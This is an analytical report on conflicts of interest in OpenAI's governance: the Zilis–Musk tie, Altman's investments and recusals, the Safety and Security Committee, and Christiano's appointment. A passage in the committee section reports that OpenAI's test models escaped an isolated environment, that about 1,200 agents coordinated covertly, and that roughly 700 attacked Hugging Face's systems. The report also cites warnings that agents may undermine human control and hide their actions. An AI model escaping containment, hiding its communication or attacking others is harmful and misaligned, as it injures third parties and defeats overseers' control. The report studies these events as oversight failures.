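In November 2024 Zilis joined Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI as a plaintiff, suing on OpenAI's behalf over the conduct of a board she had sat on. She withdrew at her own request before the trial. She testified that her views had changed after Musk criticized the Microsoft investment and after Microsoft's chief executive helped reinstate Altman in 2023. Joining the suit is evidence of her views in late 2024, more than a year after she left the board, but not of her conduct as a director.

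OpenAI's lawyers used Zilis's tie to Musk to attack her credibility and to argue that he had known about OpenAI's plans. They pointed to messages that appeared to show Zilis keeping him informed after he left the board, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The law gave Musk three years to sue and he filed in August 2024, so his claims could have been too late if he had known enough about those plans before August 2021.

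On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form and never considered whether OpenAI had wronged him, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

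The tie may have contributed to that verdict, but the jury could have reached it without considering Zilis. In her pretrial ruling, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that "those close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans". She also noted that Altman had sent Musk the terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. No one asked the jury to decide whether Zilis had breached her duties as a director.

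### Why a shareholding would have been easier

Zilis's tie to Musk involved two children and his request for secrecy, and she could not end it by selling an asset. If she had instead owned shares in a competitor, she would have known when she bought them and what they were worth. She could have declared them without exposing anyone else's private life, and the board could have told her to sell them.

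The usual rules would also have missed the relationship. The exchanges and the SEC set dollar thresholds, which would not have covered a relationship in which OpenAI paid nothing, and their lists of relatives leave out two people who have children together but live apart. Those rules did not bind OpenAI, since it was not listed. The family question on a charity's tax return would not have covered Musk either, because he had not been a director since 2018. A rule that relied on the board's judgment, like Delaware's test of a material relationship, would almost certainly have covered having children together, but only once the board knew.

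Competition law would not have covered Zilis's relationship with Musk either, although a director with children by a competitor's founder may have at least as strong a reason to favor the competitor as a director who sits on both companies' boards. Federal law bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at once. Zilis and Musk cited that law in their lawsuit when they asked the court to stop Microsoft and OpenAI from sharing directors. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request for an injunction in March 2025.

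The case is hard to judge mainly because the seriousness of Zilis's conflict depended on Musk's plans. When she joined the board in 2020, Musk was a former director whose payments to OpenAI were coming to an end. He had considered building a rival AI laboratory inside Tesla in 2017, so he was always a possible competitor, but he did not yet own a company like OpenAI. By July 2022 he was a hostile critic, and by March 2023 he had founded a direct competitor. A decision about her seat that was defensible in 2022 could be wrong a few months later, even if her own conduct had not changed.

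The board could have reviewed the decision regularly, or told Zilis to report any sign that Musk meant to compete with OpenAI. But reporting this would have required her to give OpenAI the confidential plans of her employer and the father of her children. If she could not promise to do that, the directors who wanted her removed in 2022 had the better argument.

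## Sam Altman's investments and what OpenAI's board was told

Zilis did not tell her fellow directors about one relationship. Some of them also came to believe they knew too little about the investments of Sam Altman, the chief executive they oversaw. Altman has invested in hundreds of startups, and several have since made deals with OpenAI. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, so most of his fortune depends on other companies, some of which gain when OpenAI buys from them.

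### The OpenAI Startup Fund

At the end of 2021 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund to invest in young companies. The fund had $175 million from partners such as Microsoft and none from OpenAI itself, according to Inquirer Business' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*. Despite the fund's name, Altman was its legal owner. He was also its general partner, the party that controls a venture fund and usually takes a share of the profits.

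Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had not told the board about this. Fortune (2024) listed the claim among her most striking. She said it bothered her more because Altman kept presenting himself to the board as a director with no financial interest in the company.

OpenAI had already explained the arrangement that spring, when a securities filing showed that control of the fund had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner in it since 2021. In a statement quoted by Quartz, the company called the original structure "a temporary arrangement" that involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*, OpenAI said Altman had taken legal control only to get the fund running as quickly as possible. By then he had controlled it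 for more than two years, and its gross assets had passed $325 million.

OpenAI's explanation does not contradict Toner's complaint, which was about what the board knew rather than whether Altman made money. If he stood to earn nothing, as the company says, the conflict was fairly mild. Controlling the fund could still have benefited him, because he had hundreds of startup investments of his own and could in principle have steered the fund's money towards them. Nobody has shown that he did, and Hathaway led several of the fund's best-known investments, including Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

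The omission probably mattered more as a sign of what else the directors might not know. Since 2019, OpenAI's recusal rule had depended on which directors held financial stakes in the company, so the board could apply it only if directors reported anything that might count as a stake.

### What the directors knew in November 2023

When the board dismissed Altman, its public statement about his lack of candor did not mention his investments. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that they had contributed to the board's concerns. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes the *Journal*'s investigation, directors were uneasy about how little they knew of Altman's portfolio. Some who voted to remove him thought that, without proper disclosures, they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was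 making for OpenAI.

According to Fortune (2024), Toner also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that for years Altman had withheld information from them and sometimes lied to them. Altman denies this. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, he spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but said he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

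The directors knew about some of Altman's investments. He testified that in late 2022 he asked the board to explore working with Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and vouched for it as a good deal. He chaired Helion's board at the time, which was publicly known. But the directors seem not to have had a full list of his holdings. When an investor discloses holdings one by one, as he thinks they become relevant, directors have to rely on his judgment of what is relevant. If Altman had given the board a full list and updated it every year, the directors could have checked each proposed supplier against it themselves.

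In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters as calling the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) sums up the article as a portrait of a chronic liar, omitting the word "alleged". Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor, so neither is a neutral witness. But the memos date from their years at OpenAI, which makes them better evidence than recollections offered in a lawsuit. They are much more relevant to whether the board could rely on what Altman told it than to any particular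 investment.

### The unpublished review and the new conflict policy

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board promised an independent committee to oversee a review of what had happened. The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors.

OpenAI announced the result of the lawyers' review in March 2024. According to its summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and the board's statement had given its reasons accurately. The lawyers found that the dismissal did not result from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. They also found that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal",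 and they faulted the board for acting without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

The summary does not mention Altman's investments or the Startup Fund, either as a cause of the breakdown or as something the lawyers ruled out. OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale looked into Toner's claim about the fund or what it found. No court has tested OpenAI's review in the way that exposed the gaps in the Oracle committee's report.

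In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Altman was rejoining the board and that the directors had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. The new board also set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI has not published the details of either. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman for a copy of the policy and a list of any committee investigations into his conflicts. A House committee requested much the same documents nearly two years later.

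In December 2023, before the review ended, an OpenAI spokeswoman told Fortune (2023) that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments" and followed a process for managing conflicts. The article was about Hydrazine IV, a fund of Altman's in which the University of Michigan was the only outside investor. The word "occasional" gave readers little idea of the scale of his investments, though it may have fairly described the time he spent on them. Quartz, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put his holdings at at least $2.8 billion by June 2024.

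### The deals

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives their values at the end of 2025. His stake in Helion was the largest at about $1.7 billion, followed by the payments company Stripe at $633 million and the anti-aging company Retro Biosciences at $258 million.

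The table covers the deals with the most public information, and also two proposals that OpenAI did not carry out. It draws on reporting by Reuters, Business Today and GeekWire after Altman's testimony, and on the letter from Warren and Trahan (2024).

| Company | Altman's interest | Deal with OpenAI | Who approved it | Altman's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (AI chips) | More than $1 million invested | Letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips | Not reported | Not reported |
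| Reddit (social network) | 7.6 percent of the company in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | $200 million content deal, May 2024 | OpenAI's board, by his account | Negotiated, but left final terms to the board |
| Helion (fusion power) | About a third, worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025 | Agreement on future power, 2024 | Not reported | Says he recused himself on both sides and did not sign |
| Helion | Same | Proposed investment of about $500 million | OpenAI declined | Proposed it, then stayed out of the formal decision |
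| Helion | Same | Right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035 | Not reported | Stayed out of the formal decision |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million at the end of 2025 | $10 billion of computing | Not reported | Not reported |
| Merge Labs (brain-computer interfaces) | Helped found it; director without equity | OpenAI investment announced in January 2026, amount not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
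| Stoke Space (rockets) | Investment through the family office | Proposed purchase or controlling stake, 2025 | No deal | Approached the company |

Reddit is the only company on the list for which Altman has publicly said who made the final decision. OpenAI may well have had a disinterested person approve its decisions on the others, and its unpublished policy may require this.

The size of a deal is a poor guide to how serious the conflict of interest was. The Cerebras contract is worth $10 billion, but Altman's stake was less than a thousandth of his net worth, which *Forbes* estimates at $4 billion. The FDA used similar reasoning when it granted a waiver to a member of its opioid committees. The letter of intent with Rain was much smaller, but it may have mattered far more to Rain than the Cerebras contract did to Altman.

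Altman co-founded Merge Labs and sits on its board, so he owes a duty of loyalty to it as well as to OpenAI. He cannot fully serve both companies when they negotiate with each other. Because he owns no shares in Merge Labs, a disclosure form that covered only financial interests would not reveal this conflict.

The *Journal* reported that Altman's husband had invested in Stoke Space through Hydrazine, the couple's family office. Altman suggested that OpenAI buy Stoke or take a controlling stake in it, and build data centers in space. After the newspaper asked about the talks, people close to OpenAI said they were no longer active. Nothing public indicates whether Altman had told OpenAI's board about the investment when he approached Stoke.

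### What recusal meant at Helion and Reddit

Altman was friends with Helion's founders and testified that he first invested in 2015. He became its chairman that year, shortly after recruiting it into Y Combinator, the startup program he then ran. In 2021 he invested another $375 million. By 2026 Helion had fallen behind on its promised technical milestones and was running low on cash, and he proposed that OpenAI commit about $500 million to a $1 billion funding round.

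A private company has no market price, so investors usually value it at the price paid in the latest round. Altman's proposal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation. OpenAI's money would have bought about 1.4 percent of Helion, while Altman's holding would have risen on paper from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. He had also pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan, which gave him another reason to care about their value.

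OpenAI turned the investment down but took the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. Helion has since mentioned that contract to prospective investors. Thrive Capital, an investor in OpenAI with close links to Altman, then put money into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), an article openly hostile to Altman that draws on the *Journal*. According to the article, his stake was worth $4.1 billion or more after the round. It is impossible to say how much of that increase came from the power contract, because Helion also has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028.

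Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Molo asked what this meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Recusal in that sense still allowed him to suggest a deal, argue for it and ask others to join. He also asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to back Helion while it was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. OpenAI's board could not have solved this problem by voting without Altman, because the decision was SoftBank's and SoftBank had an obvious reason to keep him happy.

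Altman's version of recusal resembles the procedure in the IRS's model policy for charities, which lets a person with an interest make a presentation before leaving the room. But a chief executive's presentation carries unusual weight, because the people who evaluate the proposal work for him. According to the *Journal*, staff who studied the Helion investment doubted its technology, and some avoided the internal channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages would end up in court. Altman's position did not decide the matter, since staff raised their doubts and OpenAI said no, but a company gets worse advice when its employees are afraid to write things down.

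A wider recusal would have been difficult. Altman said that securing energy and computing takes up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI. Every contract OpenAI signs with another power supplier affects Helion's prospects, if only by reducing how much more power OpenAI needs. To stay out of everything that could affect his stake, he would have had to give up a large part of his job. Selling his shares would have solved this, as divestment usually does for a financial interest, but a buyer for a third of an unlisted company without revenue would be hard to find.

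Altman had a more direct role in OpenAI's deal with Reddit. He was Reddit's third-largest outside shareholder when OpenAI agreed to pay for its content. Reddit's share price rose 10.5 percent on the news, adding $69 million to the value of his stake, according to Warren and Trahan. He testified that the deal came out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the background best. Others were present, and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this arrangement a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

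Altman's arrangement looks more like a waiver than a recusal. He helped negotiate the deal, so the FDA or an institutional review board would not call it a recusal. By his account, the directors knew about his stake, judged that they needed him, and kept the final decision for themselves. That is a defensible way to handle a conflict, and better than what the old board says it got. The weakness is that the terms a board is asked to approve depend on who negotiates them. A director can reject a price that is plainly too high but will seldom know whether a tougher negotiator would have got a lower one.

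Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who was also a director until November 2023, disclosed at the trial that he owns stakes in two startups Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee (2026). If he had any say over OpenAI's deals with Altman's companies, a Delaware judge would consider these interests before treating him as disinterested. It is unclear when he acquired them or whether he took part in any decisions about those deals.

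### Altman's defense

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*, a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Taylor joined the board after Altman's dismissal, so he has firsthand knowledge of Altman's conduct under the new policy but not of what Toner and her colleagues were told before it. He and Toner may each be describing the board they knew. Taylor has also backed Altman publicly throughout, and criticizing Altman's disclosures would mean criticizing his own oversight.

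Altman's actions support him to some extent. He stepped down as a director of Helion in March 2026, when Helion and OpenAI were exploring a larger deal, and he sold his Reddit shares. The Helion investment he wanted did not happen. There is no public evidence that OpenAI overpaid any of his companies. Microsoft's decision to buy Helion's power suggests that a customer could see promise in the company without Altman's encouragement, although Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest investors.

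Altman's best-known argument is that he has no equity in OpenAI, so he does not profit from its growth and has less reason to put revenue ahead of safety. He earned $66,000 there in 2024, and told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. The argument is somewhat persuasive for release decisions. Warren and Trahan replied that being on both sides of these deals might still strengthen his incentive to release products quickly, but the link is indirect, since launching a model a month early does little for a fusion company.

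Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI makes the conflict worse when OpenAI buys from a supplier he has a stake in. An executive who owns 5 percent of a company bears 5 percent of the loss when it overpays a supplier. Altman would bear almost none of the loss and would share in the supplier's gain. Republican attorneys general similarly told the SEC in a letter that his personal interests had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's financial performance.

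In an interview recorded in September 2026, Altman said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI, through an old Y Combinator investment. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called going without equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way. A simpler reason for part of the distrust is that he had a large fortune elsewhere and few people knew where.

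The jury never reached the merits, so the trial settled none of this, and no court has accepted or rejected Altman's sworn testimony about his recusals.

### The inquiries and the planned listing

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman for a briefing from whoever at OpenAI was responsible for the audit committee. He also requested all current and past conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers, and all documents about the audit committee since 2015. He set a deadline of 22 May. The committee said it was investigating whether charitable money was inflating the value of startups in which executives hold shares. The proposed Helion round would have fit that description well, but OpenAI refused to take part.

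Four days later, ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's filings before the company's IPO. They warned that state pension funds could bear the cost of any self-dealing. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* explains that index funds would probably buy the shares automatically, so savers would own them whether or not they trusted Altman. The SEC declined to comment. Reuters reported only the attorneys general's request, though Wallstreetcn describes the SEC as investigating.

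The inquiries also invite suspicion, because Comer had supported Musk's work on cutting government spending and the letters went out while Musk was in court asking a judge to remove Altman. The questions may still be fair, since Warren and Trahan, both Democrats, had asked for the conflict policy in 2024, and most of the facts in the later letters came from the *Wall Street Journal*.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document for a public share sale. OpenAI wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it expected the news to leak and had not decided when to list. Altman has since ruled out 2026, saying that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). OpenAI can keep the draft confidential until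 it decides to go ahead, but must then make it public at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors.

Parts of OpenAI's draft IPO filing have leaked. Wallstreetcn, citing *The Information*, reports that 45 percent of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties. Most of this seems to be payments for computing to investors such as Microsoft, and the figure reveals little about Altman's own companies. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the listing to bring closer scrutiny of both the related-party spending and Altman's companies.

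The public version of the filing will have to include OpenAI's related-party transactions, and Helion should certainly appear. The SEC's instructions generally exempt an interest that comes only from an insider's seat on the other company's board, or from insiders together owning less than 10 percent of that company. OpenAI may therefore not have to include Reddit, Cerebras and Merge Labs, although it could choose to. The filing also covers only three fiscal years. If OpenAI lists in 2027, that period will reach back to the start of 2024, but if it waits until 2028, the first Helion agreement will be too old to be included.

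OpenAI must describe its policy for approving such deals and name any reported deal from the period for which it did not follow that policy. Warren, Trahan and Comer all asked for the policy itself. Investors would get only a description, but OpenAI and its directors could face legal claims if that description were false or misleading.

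## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Paul Christiano's two roles

Altman's investments mostly affect what OpenAI buys. The Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the company from releasing a dangerous model, has also had conflicts of interest. The most obvious was that Altman used to sit on it.

### A safety committee with the chief executive on it

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. That month two leaders of the company's research on controlling advanced AI, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and Leike complained in public that safety had lost out to "shiny products". The committee was to review OpenAI's safety processes and advise the board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its members. He could explain how the company worked and make its staff cooperate, but he was also responsible for the processes under review. An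 institutional review board would have let him answer questions but not take part in the review.

In September 2024 OpenAI's board rebuilt the committee without Sam Altman. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who had joined the board a month earlier and runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Inside Philanthropy. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. After that, nobody on the committee worked for the company.

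A year later, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and both made the committee's authority a condition. The California Attorney General required the Foundation and the commercial company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the Attorney General a copy and give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained similar terms. Under both agreements, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees without being a director, and must receive the information its directors regularly get. He can therefore follow the company's plans without owing a duty to its shareholders.

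Outsiders know much less about how far these powers reach. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 written consent in which the board defined the committee's job. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI counts as a safety or security decision. The group asks, for example, whether the committee had any say over the company's contract with the Pentagon.

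### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had delayed a model by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review. He added that the company had not pushed back.

Kolter was under oath, so he would have taken a considerable risk by inventing the delays. But he was also a director of the defendant's parent, which had a strong interest in making its safeguards look real, and the public does not know which models he meant or what worried the committee. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has so far asked only for delays they could easily accept. A request to hold back a model while a competitor was releasing one would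 be a harder test.

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be separate found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. The company then took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

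The committee's mandate covers the development of models as well as their release, so the tests fell within it. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. This is appropriate, though the investigation needs to cover why the committee itself did not step in sooner. The board of Blue Bell, the ice cream maker in *Marchand*, had no rule requiring managers to pass on safety reports. OpenAI's agreements entitle the committee's chair to such information once the company's directors have it, but this does not help if the directors never receive it.

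Staffing may be a simpler problem. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation's directors could therefore give the committee a staff, though nearly all of them also sit on the board of the company that would have to supply it.

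### Two boards with nearly the same members

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July, which raised the number of shared directors from seven to nine. In September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. If the Foundation's board now considered replacing the company's directors, nine of its eleven members would have a personal interest in the outcome.

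OpenAI's argument against fragmented governance has some force. Directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans early and don't have to rely on what its managers choose to pass on. The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, so their two sets of duties should coincide there. But a decision to release a model is usually a commercial decision too, and directors who have just worked on the company's revenue forecast will find it hard to set it aside. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

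The attorneys general asked for two remedies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer together with outside lawyers. The Foundation also had a year to ensure that a second director, besides Kolter, served only on its board.

Christiano's appointment met that duty about six weeks before the deadline. In its account of its structure as of June 2026, OpenAI wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there, which suggests the company expected to move an existing director. Instead, it added a new one, which met the requirement without removing anyone from the company's board. The Delaware terms plainly allow this, because they require only that two directors not sit on the company's board. California's text refers to "at least one current" director, which a strict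 reader might take to mean someone already serving in October 2025. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh assessment published a year after the agreements, accepts that Christiano counts, although it calls the appointment the bare minimum.

If the other members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are the same as in 2025, three of its five members (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) are also directors of the company whose releases the committee can halt.

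### Directors who run OpenAI's customers

Not For Private Gain lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is Altman, and the other five all sit on both boards.

| Director | Business | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Chief executive of Sierra, which makes customer-service chatbots | Sierra uses OpenAI's models and is one of its partners |
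| Adam D'Angelo, member of the safety committee | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major customer; D'Angelo also holds equity in Cerebras, which sells computing to OpenAI |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Head of the digital bank Nubank | Customer |
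| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | Customer |

Kolter is not on the list. The list relies on public information, so a director's absence from it does not prove that the director has no ties.

OpenAI nevertheless describes Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent directors, and its agreement with California allows this. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of" the company's board, could compromise their judgment. If most directors have business ties, they will be deciding whether one another's ties matter. OpenAI has not published its reasons for treating any of them as independent. The reasons could be good, for instance that a customer's spending is too small to affect either side.

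The stock exchanges' tests offer a rough check on that, although they do not bind OpenAI until it lists. Under Nasdaq's test, a director who runs one of OpenAI's customers fails only if the customer's payments exceed 5 percent of OpenAI's revenue. That revenue is billions of dollars a year, so all four customers in the table would almost certainly pass. The New York Stock Exchange instead sets the limit at 2 percent of the customer's own revenue or $1 million, whichever is greater. Nubank and BNY are large enough that they would probably pass that test too. Sierra and Quora are much smaller, and a company that builds its products on OpenAI's models could easily spend more than 2 percent of its revenue on them. Taylor might therefore count as independent on one exchange and not on the other.

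A customer may want OpenAI to be careful. A bank, for example, has strong reasons to want secure models, because a leak or an attack through its supplier would be very expensive. But customers also want good models soon and on good terms, and they depend on the goodwill of OpenAI's managers to get them.

D'Angelo's position is the most delicate because he helps decide whether to hold back models that Poe would offer its users. But Poe also offers models from OpenAI's competitors, so any single release matters less to it. His record also counts in his favor, since he was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, when Quora was already running Poe. Dismissing a chief executive is a much more hostile act than the vote that the court discounted in *Marchand*.

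Some associations damage a director's reputation without creating a conflict of interest. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, resigned from OpenAI's board on 19 November 2025 after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, 2025). Summers said that he was "deeply ashamed" of having kept in touch with Epstein. But Epstein had died in 2019, and there is no public evidence that he had a stake in OpenAI or that the correspondence influenced Summers's work there, including his part in the review of Altman's dismissal. Recusal would not have helped, because the question was whether Summers was fit to serve on the board at all. By contrast, there is nothing discreditable in Christiano having shared a house with Dario Amodei, but it raises a conflict-of-interest concern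 because Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor.

### The government adviser on the committee

The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026. He joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, as Kolter already was. He remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he had worked on evaluating frontier models, including their capabilities relevant to national security.

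To address the conflict between the two roles, the Foundation wrote in a footnote that Christiano will recuse himself in his government job from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations." US law already bars federal officials from matters that would affect the finances of an organization they direct, unless they obtain a waiver, so he would have had to stay out of most decisions about OpenAI. The promise to stay out of every evaluation probably goes further than the law. It prevents him from judging Anthropic's or Google's models while he is a director of their competitor, and from seeing new confidential results about them.

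That recusal is broad and simple enough for his colleagues at CAISI to apply. But CAISI also develops guidance and standards, and the footnote leaves unclear whether an industry-wide standard would count as an OpenAI-related matter. If CAISI drafted guidance on how developers should protect their models from theft, for example, OpenAI would have to decide whether to follow it. Christiano, who holds strong public views on the subject, could help write that guidance without evaluating any models.

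Recusal also cannot erase what Christiano already knows. His earlier work at CAISI may have taught him about weaknesses in competitors' models or how the government designs its tests. Knowing the tests could help OpenAI make its models safer, or only help the models pass. Officials have legal duties to protect confidential information, and nobody has suggested that Christiano has broken them. His colleagues at CAISI are also in a difficult position, because they will keep testing OpenAI's models knowing that one of their advisers sits on the company's safety committee.

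The timing is also unclear. The footnote describes what Christiano will do, but the announcement does not state when OpenAI first approached him or whether he withdrew from its affairs at CAISI during their talks. Government ethics rules already treat such talks as a conflict of interest. He may well have withdrawn at the right time, and publishing the dates would show whether he did.

### Ties the recusal does not cover

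The footnote restricts only Christiano's government work. His other ties matter mainly for his work at OpenAI, and the Foundation has published no recusal covering that work.

As an OpenAI employee, Christiano did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He left in 2021, so he would pass the exchanges' employment test. An overseer might still be reluctant to criticize old colleagues or methods he helped develop, but there is little sign of this in Christiano's case. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned that training AI agents to maximize reward may lead them to undermine human control and hide what they have done.

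A financial interest would be easier to check. Current and former employees hold part of the company's shares, and the announcement does not state whether Christiano kept any from his time there or whether the Foundation pays him. If he holds equity, he stands to gain from releases he has the power to delay.

His ties to Anthropic could bias him in the opposite direction. He was close to Amodei when they shared a house, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. He also served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he joined the US government in 2024.

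The trusteeship now seems the weaker tie. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, and whatever Christiano learned about its plans is more than two years old, a long time in this industry. The friendship is harder to assess, since the public does not know how close the two men still are. Under *Beam*, having once shared a house would probably not be enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. But delaying an OpenAI model would help Anthropic, so a critic could attribute a delay to friendship even if the safety reasons were excellent. As an observer on OpenAI's board, he also hears commercial plans that Anthropic would like to know, much as Karnofsky did as a director in 2021. There is no evidence that he has favored Anthropic or told it anything.

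The Foundation's announcement mentions Christiano's past at OpenAI, his government work and the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he founded. It does not mention Anthropic or its trust, and neither does his own statement. His ties to both were widely known, so the other directors surely knew about them, but someone who read only the announcement would not have.

### METR and the July incident

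The announcement also leaves out METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center before becoming a separate organization. On 26 August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. Two weeks later, Christiano joined the committee overseeing OpenAI's own investigation.

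The timing mostly removes the concern about a conflict of interest in METR's review, which came out before Christiano had any announced role at OpenAI. If OpenAI was already talking to him in August, the review involved a company that was recruiting the founder of METR's parent organization. That would matter only if METR's staff knew about the talks or still had reason to please him, and nothing public suggests either.

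The committee's use of the review raises a more lasting problem. A founder may trust work by people he once hired too readily, or judge it too harshly in an effort to seem fair. If METR's findings conflict with OpenAI's own account, the committee has to decide which to believe. Christiano is probably better able to judge the technical argument than any other member except Kolter, but he also has the closest link to one of the parties.

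In November 2026 METR became one of four outside organizations that assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR can't get this access without OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI's choice of assessors affects METR's standing in its field. The committee Christiano sits on has an interest in both the findings and the terms of access.

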